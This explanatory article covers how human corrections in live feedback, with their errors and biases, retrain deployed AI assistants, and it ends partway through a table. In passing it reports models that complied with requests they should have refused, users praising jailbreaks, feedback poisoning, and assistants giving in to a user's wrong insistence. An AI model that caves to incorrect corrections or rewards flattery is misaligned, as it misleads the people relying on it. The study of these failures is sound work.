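# Human error in live feedback that continuously retrains deployed AI assistants

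## How does live feedback retrain a deployed assistant?

Most AI assistants run on large language models, neural networks that produce text from patterns in their training data. A model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually leave the weights unchanged between releases, which may be months apart. Some companies now update them much more often. They record how people react to the assistant's answers during ordinary use, train the model further on those reactions, and release the new version to the same people.

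A corrector is anyone whose reaction becomes training data in this way. Some correctors are ordinary users. Others are operators, who work with the assistant as part of a job, such as support agents who check drafts before customers see them. A feedback event is one recorded reaction to one output. Retraining on live feedback predates the current products. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2023) repeatedly retrained an agent on the yes-or-no signals that people gave while watching it work, and its accuracy at carrying out instructions rose by 15.4 percentage points. But people make mistakes, and a mistaken reaction can be used to train the next version.

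### One turn of the cycle

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly complete example from customer support at the lodging company Airbnb. When a customer sends a message, the system looks up policies and past cases that seem relevant, and a language model drafts two replies. An operator, who also has to answer the customer, marks which reply is better and by how much, records whether they will use it and why, checks whether the documents behind it were relevant, and names any that the system missed.

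Software then turns these records into training examples and filters out the ones that look inconsistent. Further training on the remaining examples adjusts the model's weights. The new model replaces the current one only if it does well on a fixed set of test requests, called a release gate. It then drafts replies for the next customers, and operators react to those drafts. Airbnb repeats this process weekly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor can repeat it every five hours.

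Turning a reaction into a training example is awkward because somebody has to decide in advance what a click, an edit or a silence will count as. That decision then applies to every event of that type.

### What a reaction shows about the answer

Acceptance of a suggestion is easy to record, but it can overstate how useful the suggestion was. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that programmers initially accepted 65.9% of a tool's suggestions. The figure falls to 49.1% after excluding those they then deleted or heavily rewrote, so about a quarter of the accepted suggestions did not last. Cursor tracks whether an edit stays in the code, which is a better measure, but code can also stay because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

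An edit carries more information because it shows what the corrector wanted instead, but it does not always mark an error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* covers AI-drafted notes from 200 medical encounters. Clinical facts dominated the changes, with orders for tests and procedures first at 40.0%, compared with 11.6% for terminology and 7.2% for style. But *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews in which clinicians also described cutting drafts that were too long and rewording ones that read like a transcript. Training a model on all such edits alike does not separate factual corrections from changes to length or wording. An edit also does not show that the sentences around it are correct, since the corrector may have skimmed them.

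Rejection is harder to interpret than acceptance. A programmer may dismiss a correct suggestion because it came at the wrong moment. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, a support assistant whose designers treat a click on "Accept" as strong endorsement. They left out a negative button because people's reasons for disapproval were too inconsistent to use.

Another problem with ratings and emoji is that hardly anyone gives them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, often as a warm way to end a conversation. A model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Meta's social chat products left a useful clarifying question unrated and gave the thumbs-up to the concrete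 answer that followed. Such ratings favour long answers over questions, even though the question may have made the answer good.

A comparison between two answers shows only which one the corrector ranked higher, and both could be wrong. The ranking can also conflict with what the corrector does next. Reviewers at Airbnb look for cases where an operator marks one reply as better but sends the other.

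Written or spoken replies are richer, but many concern one person's wishes. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has not found a mistake in the recipe. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model classified only 47.9% of critical replies from real conversations as applying to everyone asking the same question. Praise is rare and sometimes misplaced. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that users praised answers in which the model had complied with a request it should have refused.

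The most common reaction is silence, and designers disagree about how to treat it. Vigil counts an answer as correct if the conversation moves on without returning to the topic. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a negative example. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built a system that learns nothing from silence.

Kongsilp points out that a reaction contains no information the user did not have, and this limit applies to all of these events. In one of Kongsilp's tests, simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether their booking or order had changed. The software interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

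### Three routes into the weights

Suppose an assistant drafts a reply telling a customer that a refund takes ten days, and an operator changes "ten" to "five". Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit like this can provide data for three kinds of training.

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Training raises the probability that the model will write the operator's corrected text when it is given the same request. The model copies everything in that text, including any mistakes the operator left in.

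Alternatively, the original and the edited reply can form a preference pair: two outputs for one request, with a record of which was preferred. Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how good an output is. The standard formula, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, gives each output a hidden quality score u and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

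P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and as the gap grows, the higher-scoring reply's chance approaches certainty. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant's weights to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The edited reply in a pair only needs to be better than the draft, not ideal. If the operator was mistaken and the draft was better, the pair trains the assistant to favor the worse reply.

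Reinforcement learning needs only a number for each output, the reward, and makes outputs with high rewards more probable. The reward can come from a reward model or directly from the event. For the refund edit, it could be a penalty that grows with the amount of text changed. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from code completion. An accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion gets 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when p is below 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated. The formula does not measure whether the code works. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, partly because the reward may be faulty.

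Some variants do not fit neatly into the three. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the model the user's next message, measure how that changes the probability of each word it had written, and train towards the changed probabilities, with no rating or label. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) store lessons in a memory and keep their weights frozen, so errors persist through the memory rather than through retraining. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) retrain a support model at the food-delivery service Keeta on its own failures, but an outside AI model finds those failures without using the operators' reactions.

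### What changes when nobody buys the labels

Developers have trained models on human judgements for years, mostly from paid annotators who work through prepared items under written guidelines. Developers can inspect these judgements before training starts, but they lose much of this control when they train on live feedback.

A live event normally has one corrector, since one support agent usually answers each customer. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of chat replies, then trained reward models on different selections of the labels. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair worked about as well as training on only the unanimous pairs, with 70.96% and 70.86% accuracy respectively when tested on unanimous pairs. But testing on single labels hid the improvement. Before training, the model's choices matched 59.0% of single labels and 66.8% of unanimous ones.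 Training on the unanimous pairs raised the second figure by four points but didn't change the first, so anyone with only single labels would have concluded that the training had failed. The annotators judged which reply was more engaging, which is a matter of taste, so the result may not carry over to questions of fact.

Correctors also choose when to respond. If one message in a thousand gets a heart, the messages with hearts are a poor sample of all messages. If feedback becomes optional, Zhao and colleagues propose correcting for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely receive it.

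An annotator who writes an answer from scratch has to work out what it should contain, but an operator who is shown a plausible draft can send it with one click. A wrong answer that reads well may therefore get through. Leaving a wrong output unchanged is called undercorrection, and changing a right output into a wrong one is called overcorrection.

The last difference is that an error in live feedback affects later training data, unlike an error in a purchased dataset. When the assistant learns from a bad correction, it gives different answers the next day, and correctors' responses to those answers become new training data.

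Misra and colleagues argue that people who edit text for their own use have a stake in getting it right, whereas hired annotators usually need a quality check. This is a fair point about someone correcting their own email, but it is weaker for a support agent, because most of the mistakes affect the customer instead.

### Four kinds of error

Random errors are slips, such as a misplaced click or a line the operator skipped, that could as easily have affected another answer. Because they don't consistently favor one kind of answer, they partly cancel out as feedback events accumulate.

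Systematic errors recur on the same kind of answer. Operators may share a wrong belief about a refund rule, or users may reward flattery at the end of a chat, as Nie and colleagues observed. More data does not help, because each new piece of feedback repeats the same mistake.

Drifting errors change over time, as when tired operators let more mistakes through or some operators keep applying a policy after the company has replaced it. This drift in the correctors' standards is distinct from drift in the model's behaviour, though either can contribute to the other. Zhao and colleagues warn of fatigue among operators who annotate for long periods, and say their pilot was too short to show how annotation habits change.

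Malicious errors come from poisoning, which means giving feedback intended to make the trained model worse or biased. Intent distinguishes them from other errors. A user who praises a model for breaking its safety rules may only want another forbidden answer and not be thinking about training, but the recorded feedback looks the same as poisoning.

### A support desk on its first day

Suppose a support assistant drafts 1,000 answers a day and operators check every draft. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Of the drafts, 20% are wrong (the error rate, q). Operators fix 70% of the wrong drafts (the catch rate, r) and leave the other 30% unfixed (the blind-spot rate, 1 − r). They also turn 5% of the right drafts into wrong ones (the overcorrection rate, s). The example assumes that every fix to a wrong draft is right.

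| | Operator changes it | Operator leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 140 fixed | 60 missed | 200 |
| Right drafts | 40 spoiled | 760 untouched | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The operators are clearly useful. Customers receive 100 wrong answers where the assistant alone would have sent 200. Yet 40 of the 180 corrections do harm, or 22%. In general the harmful share is

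(1 − q)s / [(1 − q)s + qr] = 0.04 / 0.18 ≈ 22%.

An overcorrection rate of 5% affects 40 drafts because it applies to the 800 right ones, whereas the catch rate applies to only the 200 wrong ones. The balance will shift on later days as the model changes.

How much error reaches the weights depends on how the feedback is used in training. If the assistant imitates all 1,000 final answers, it copies 100 wrong ones, or 10%. Preference pairs come only from the 180 changed drafts, and 22% of them favor the wrong answer. Rewarding every unchanged draft reinforces 820 drafts, of which 60 (about 7%) are wrong, and withholds the reward from 40 correct drafts that were changed.

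The effect of the 40 spoiled answers also depends on how they are distributed. If they are scattered across the desk's topics, they are outnumbered by hundreds of correct ones. But if they all concern one refund rule that the operators remember wrongly, nearly all the feedback on that rule may support the same wrong answer.

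## How often are live corrections wrong, and what information is left in them?

The example support desk's 70% catch rate and 5% overcorrection rate were invented. These rates are hard to measure at a real desk because nobody has a list of the wrong answers that operators left uncorrected, so researchers plant the errors themselves.

### Checking figures that have a right answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure labeled as an AI's suggestion, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the wrong suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task, and experts had already worked out the right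 answers.

The experiment varied three things independently. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if their accuracy put them in the top 10%. Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and four of them came with a wrong suggestion.

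Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, 68% if they had to type corrections and 66% if they didn't. They caught 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counts, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected some correct suggestions: 79% of participants rejected one for the technology company BlackBerry, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

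As a rough estimate, if the four wrong suggestions were one of each type (wrong year, wrong category, misspelling, broken rule), participants caught about 67% of them on average. Overall accuracy of 67% would mean they also rejected about a third of the correct suggestions. Most of those rejections were of the BlackBerry suggestion. By this estimate, participants rejected the other two correct suggestions about 10% of the time.

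Having to type a correction made participants correct less often. They let more wrong suggestions through but also rejected fewer right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The small gain in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and time spent. Beck and colleagues treat the typing requirement mainly as a hazard, and suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another fix them. That seems sensible where a missed error does serious harm. However, more than half of the scored suggestions in the study were wrong, while right drafts at the support desk outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so requiring a little typing there might improve the corrections that go into training.

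Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The researchers think participants may already have been trying their best at a hard task. But a small chance of winning 75 pence is a weak test of whether pay matters, and it provides little evidence about an operator whose job depends on being accurate. Participants also spent about the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), so developers should not expect to identify drafts with missed errors from reading time.

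Attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favorable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct suggestions. The remaining participants, recruited without the survey, performed like those with favorable views. This is a problem for live feedback because people who choose to use an assistant every day probably like AI more than average, so they may miss more of its errors.

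A smaller, older experiment found a similar weakness. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*) asked 18 people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, to accept or reject a model's identifications of birds, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw a fixed explanation of the model's choice accepted 85% of the correct identifications but rejected only 60% of the wrong ones. Others could point the model at different parts of the picture and see whether its answer changed, but this did not help overall. When the model kept giving the same wrong answer, these participants rejected it only 53% of the time. The repetition seems to have reassured them.

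Suppose that the operators at the support desk performed like these students, with r = 0.60 and s = 0.15. With 20% of drafts wrong, the harmful share of their corrections would be

(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%.

In the bird experiment, where half of the identifications were wrong, the same formula gives 20%. So equally skilled people produce worse corrections, on average, when they work with a better assistant. The 50% is not a forecast, because operators know their company's policies better than most students know birds, and they would probably reject fewer drafts if they rarely saw a bad one. But it does show that a catch rate alone is a poor guide to how trustworthy the corrections are.

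### Why correctors make the same mistakes

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many of the errors came from seeing the AI's answer. We can expect that some did, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, whoever gave it (anchoring), and to rely too much on an answer because a machine gave it (automation bias).

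In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much AI suggestions influence people on a task with no single right answer. They had 410 people label quotations from community discussions, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Each New York quotation could receive any of 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family, and was labelled by five people. Some people worked unaided, and others saw labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had suggested.

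A majority of the five people chose only 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they had not seen the suggestions. Among people who had seen them, the figure was between 81% and 87%, whether or not the screen said that the suggestions came from an AI. All five people agreed on 38% of the suggested labels when the interface highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% without help. Carelessness does not explain this very well, because the people with suggestions took no less time and did about as well on questions that checked whether they understood the task. They also felt more confident.

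The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher because those people had largely copied the suggestions, not because the model had done any better.

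The suggestions may have improved the labels by reminding people of something in the quotation that they had overlooked. This is hard to rule out when the labels are a matter of interpretation, so the jump from 40% to over 80% measures influence, not error. A hiring study gives a clearer case, because the bias in people's choices came from the model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job candidates alongside simulated AI models that preferred some races to others. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time.

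Everybody who saw a recommendation in that experiment knew it came from an AI, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from automation bias. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separates them by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* adds that the participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Everybody had a wrong score to anchor on, so any difference must come from the label. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that after the teachers' revisions, harsh scores stayed 22% further from a fair mark if they carried the AI label. For scores that were too generous, the label made no significant difference. Automation bias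 therefore seems to affect experienced professionals, but it doesn't apply to every kind of mistake.

Both biases make errors systematic. When five people each look up a refund rule, they may misread it in different ways, and a majority vote will usually remove the mistakes. But if they all check the same wrong draft, they can all miss the same error, which a vote won't remove. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on part-of-speech labelling that found more systematic errors when people corrected a machine's labels than when they worked from scratch.

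The table below shows how this affects voting. Its figures are calculated from their own results, using the share of people who misjudged each of three suggestions. They show how often a majority of five people would be wrong, and how often two people would agree, if everyone decided independently.

| Suggestion | One person is wrong | Majority of five is wrong | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
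| Misspelled number | 18% | 4% | 70% |
| Figure that breaks the rules | 69% | 82% | 57% |
| Correct figure for BlackBerry | 79% | 93% | 67% |

Voting works well for the misspelled number but makes the results worse for the other two. Two people agree about BlackBerry nearly as often as they agree about the misspelling, but they are usually both wrong about BlackBerry and both right about the misspelling. Anyone who measured quality by agreement would rate the two sets of judgments about equally. Beck and colleagues warn that studies which judged the quality of corrected labels by agreement may have overestimated it for this reason.

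Live feedback often comes from only one corrector per event, so there is no majority vote to take. The same false agreement can still build up across conversations, as with the misremembered refund rule at the support desk. Agreement would be much better evidence if some of the operators answered the customer before seeing the assistant's draft, but then the assistant would not save them any time.

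### Who gives feedback

All of these experiments asked for an answer to every item, whereas users of a deployed assistant respond only when they choose to.

Liu and colleagues read about a hundred conversations from two public collections of chat logs and marked every user message that commented on the previous answer. Very little of this feedback was positive. In LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare chatbots, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onward. In WildChat, which comes from a service that gave people free access in return for their conversations, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

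Most people who get what they want presumably leave, so long conversations are disproportionately the ones that went badly. These conversations also supply most of the feedback. A developer who trains on this feedback learns a lot about a minority of difficult conversations and hardly anything about the answers that satisfied someone immediately. Refusals are not the main cause of the complaints, since they made up under 3% of answers in both collections and were not noticeably more common before a complaint.

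The meaning of praise also varies between sites. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise scored below average on a standard rubric for clear and demanding questions, and many were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules. In WildChat, they scored above average, possibly because users were praising good answers to hard questions. Treating praise as a reward could therefore be reasonable in WildChat but harmful in LMSYS. Some users also thank an assistant without noticing that it has failed.

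Some of the error comes from the language models that developers use to find feedback in conversations, where most comments are unlabeled. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with an improved set of instructions, on conversations in which all the feedback was already marked. The model found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback. The rest were ordinary messages, such as new questions. Newer models are probably better at this, but developers who mine conversations for feedback should measure their model's accuracy before blaming users for noisy data.

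### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some correctors may not have a view at all, even a mistaken one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They borrow the idea of a non-attitude from research on opinion polls. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and had answered because someone asked.

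Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that one person gave to very similar items in two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, which covers conversations with chatbots, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (36%). The PluriHarms figure is weaker evidence of error, because four of the seven pairs of requests really did differ in how harmful they were. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of the score differences were larger than 30 points. One person scored a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0.

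They then sorted 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM, in which the request and the answer were identical each time, by likely cause. They attributed 25 (57%) to non-attitudes, where the person seemed to have no real opinion to express. For example, one person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were what psychologists call constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like misunderstandings of the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not settled.

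The 57% describes only cases that were already inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings have no preference behind them. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgment about which exchanges a person could plausibly have a view on. Still, separating weak preferences from absent ones is useful for training. Someone who picks answer A over answer B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and more ratings will reveal it. If there was never a preference, more ratings at best average out to nothing and at worst reflect something irrelevant, like the wording of the question.

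More worryingly, inconsistency may skew ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, people with above-average inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This result is hard to interpret, because someone who gives nearly everything a score of 100 will look extremely consistent. Removing inconsistent people may therefore partly select for strict raters instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

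They argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the type of content. They also could not predict who would be inconsistent from age, politics or other personal traits, so a company could not easily screen such people out in advance.

This problem probably matters much less when an operator changes "ten days" to "five" than when a user clicks on a star rating. The operator is making a factual claim, which may be wrong but does mean something. The people in these collections also had to give a number, whereas a user with no opinion can usually skip the question. Optional feedback should therefore contain fewer empty answers, though it has the selection problems described above. Requiring everyone to respond has the opposite effect.

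### Does the feedback still improve the model?

Feedback with all these faults could still be worth training on. Two studies of ordinary chat logs seem to disagree about whether it is.

Liu and colleagues collected conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the original request. They gave it only the request in one version, and added the first answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers from one version or the other. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the chatbots in the logs, so training on either version could help. Comparing the two shows what the complaint itself adds.

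GPT-4 graded the results on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that researchers wrote. The study also used 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder and come from real users. Higher scores are better, but the two scales are not comparable.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
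|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped on MT-Bench in three of four cases but hurt on WildBench in every case. The paper describes this as no gain on the harder benchmark, which understates the result, since both Vicuna models scored below Vicuna's 26.0 from before this training. A simpler method, which made praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely without using what the user had said, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score, to 21.3 and 24.3.

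Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training on complaints encourages a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions. For the person who wanted a vegan pasta recipe, the new answer is vegan, but the training example contains only the original request for pasta, so the model could learn to add a restriction that the next person never asked for. Another possible cause is the automatic search for complaints, which mistook many ordinary messages for feedback.

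Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is fine but that researchers evaluate it the wrong way. In one version of their experiment, an AI model planted 2,000 errors in good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step, and wrote short complaints like those a user might send. The other version used 1,000 real complaints from conversations. In both, a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) revised each faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without it.

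Both models fixed more answers when they had the complaint. On planted errors, the larger model fixed 86.3% of the answers without the complaint and 95.6% with it, while the smaller model's rate rose from about half to about 80%. Real complaints raised the larger model's rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%. In a further test on planted errors, telling the larger model only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down does, added 3.4 percentage points, while a complaint that explained the fix added 9.3.

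The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. For real conversations, it mostly chose the revision written without feedback. To check whether this was a mistake, the researchers kept only the cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge picked the fixed answer in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It did better on planted errors, at 55% and 81%. Revisions without feedback tended to improve the style but leave the error in, and the judge seems to have chosen them for their style.

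The 34% figure from real conversations depends on another AI judge, which did see the complaint, to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. This judge agreed well with human annotators on planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On real complaints kappa was only 0.24, which makes the 34% less reliable, because people often disagreed with the judge about what counted as fixed.

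More importantly for retraining, that judge checked whether the revision did what the user wanted. If a user wrongly insists that refunds take ten days and the assistant gives in, the judge would count the problem as fixed. This can't happen with the planted errors, because the model that wrote the complaints had the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that models can use correct feedback, including feedback about errors they would not have found alone, but it doesn't measure how often users are correct.

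The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that automatic judges that aren't shown the complaint prefer answers written without it. In Liu and colleagues' LMSYS comparison, the answer that used the complaint won only 19% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation for this is plausible, but it fits less well with another result. When the reward model was given what the user had said, the answer that used the complaint still won only 48% of the time. However, that figure is an average over all cases, including those where both answers were fine, so it could hide a real advantage in a few of them.

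The disagreement is about training, and only Liu and colleagues have results on that. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise individual answers without changing any weights, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. They also found that models are worse at judging errors they can't repair alone, so a biased judge might explain the poor scores on WildBench, which is the harder benchmark. But GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and it mostly gave the models trained on complaints better marks on MT-Bench. It would therefore have to be biased against those models on WildBench but not on MT-Bench.

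It seems more likely that a correction can be right for one conversation and still be a bad general lesson. One test, which neither study ran, would be to train one model on all of the complaints and another on only those that apply to everyone, then check both against questions with known answers.

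## Can a corrector's reliability be estimated when nobody knows the right answer?

A company that retrains on live corrections rarely knows which answers were wrong, but it can see how often its correctors agree. Sometimes that is enough to estimate how accurate each corrector is. This mainly requires correctors to make their mistakes independently, but those who look at the same draft often make related mistakes.

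### The Dawid-Skene model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their method, now the standard one, comes from medicine, where clinicians may record different answers about the same patient and never find out who was right.

Their model assumes that every item has a true label that nobody sees. At a support desk, the label could be whether a draft is right or wrong. Each corrector has a confusion matrix, which is a table of how likely they are to give each verdict for each true label. With two labels, it contains the catch rate r and the overcorrection rate s:

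| | Corrector flags it | Corrector accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | r | 1 − r |
| Draft is right | s | 1 − s |

Anyone who knew these rates, and the share of drafts that are wrong (q), could calculate how likely each draft is to be wrong. Anyone who knew which drafts were wrong could get the rates by counting. The company knows neither, so the method guesses one and then alternates between the two:

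1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each corrector flags wrong drafts and right ones.
3. Use the resulting rates to recalculate the probability that each draft is wrong.
4. Count again using those probabilities, and repeat until the figures settle.

Suppose the current estimates are q = 20%, and r = 70% and s = 5% for each of three operators. Two of them flag a draft and the third accepts it. The two possibilities have these probabilities:

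wrong: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0294

right: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0019

The draft is therefore wrong with probability 0.0294 / 0.0313, or about 94%. If only one operator had flagged it, the probability would be 26%. The next count treats the draft as 0.94 of a wrong draft and 0.06 of a right one, which lowers the estimated catch rate for the operator who accepted it.

Multiplying the operators' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one operator's verdict gives no further information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists a second one, that each person behaves the same way throughout. Both assumptions are doubtful for live feedback.

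The alternating procedure, called expectation-maximization or EM, never makes the fit worse, but it can settle on a solution that is not the best. It also needs plenty of data. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the number of unknowns grows with the number of correctors and with the square of the number of labels. Each corrector has two rates to estimate when there are two labels and 90 when there are ten.

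With enough data, expectation-maximization (EM) can beat a simple vote. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, compared the two on six public datasets with known answers. EM made fewer errors on three, cutting the error rate from 24% to 10% in the best case, and tied on the others. But these datasets had about 6 to 39 labels per item, while a live feedback event normally has one.

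### Recovering accuracy from agreement

A simpler version of the model shows where the information comes from. Suppose each corrector is equally good at judging right and wrong drafts, so that a single accuracy p describes them. Two correctors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

It helps to rescale both quantities so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Let a = 2 × accuracy − 1 and c = 2 × agreement − 1. Substituting p = (1 + a)/2 into the formula gives an agreement of (1 + a₁a₂)/2, and therefore

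c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂.

Now take three operators who agree with each other at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two values that involve operator 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other two operators:

a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So a₁ = 0.8, and operator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing any right answers, gives a₂² = 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36 and a₃² = 0.32 × 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.16, so operators 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

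Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, turned this calculation into a method that updates with each new item. They proved that no other method could need much less data in the hardest cases, and they worked out when a solution exists.

The method needs at least three correctors whose accuracy differs from chance. Two are not enough, because agreement of about 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, 85% and 85%, or 100% and 74%. The method must also assume that the correctors are better than chance on average, because three operators with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as three with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

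That assumption is reasonable for a whole desk but not for every topic. If most operators misremember one refund rule, an analysis of refund drafts alone would rate the operators who are most often wrong as the most reliable.

### When everyone copies the same mistake

Suppose the same three operators accept the model's wrong answer together on one item in ten, because it looks plausible. On the other nine they judge independently, as before. Their true accuracies fall to 0.9 × 90% = 81%, 0.9 × 80% = 72% and 0.9 × 70% = 63%. But they always agree on the copied items, so their agreement rises:

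| Pair | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
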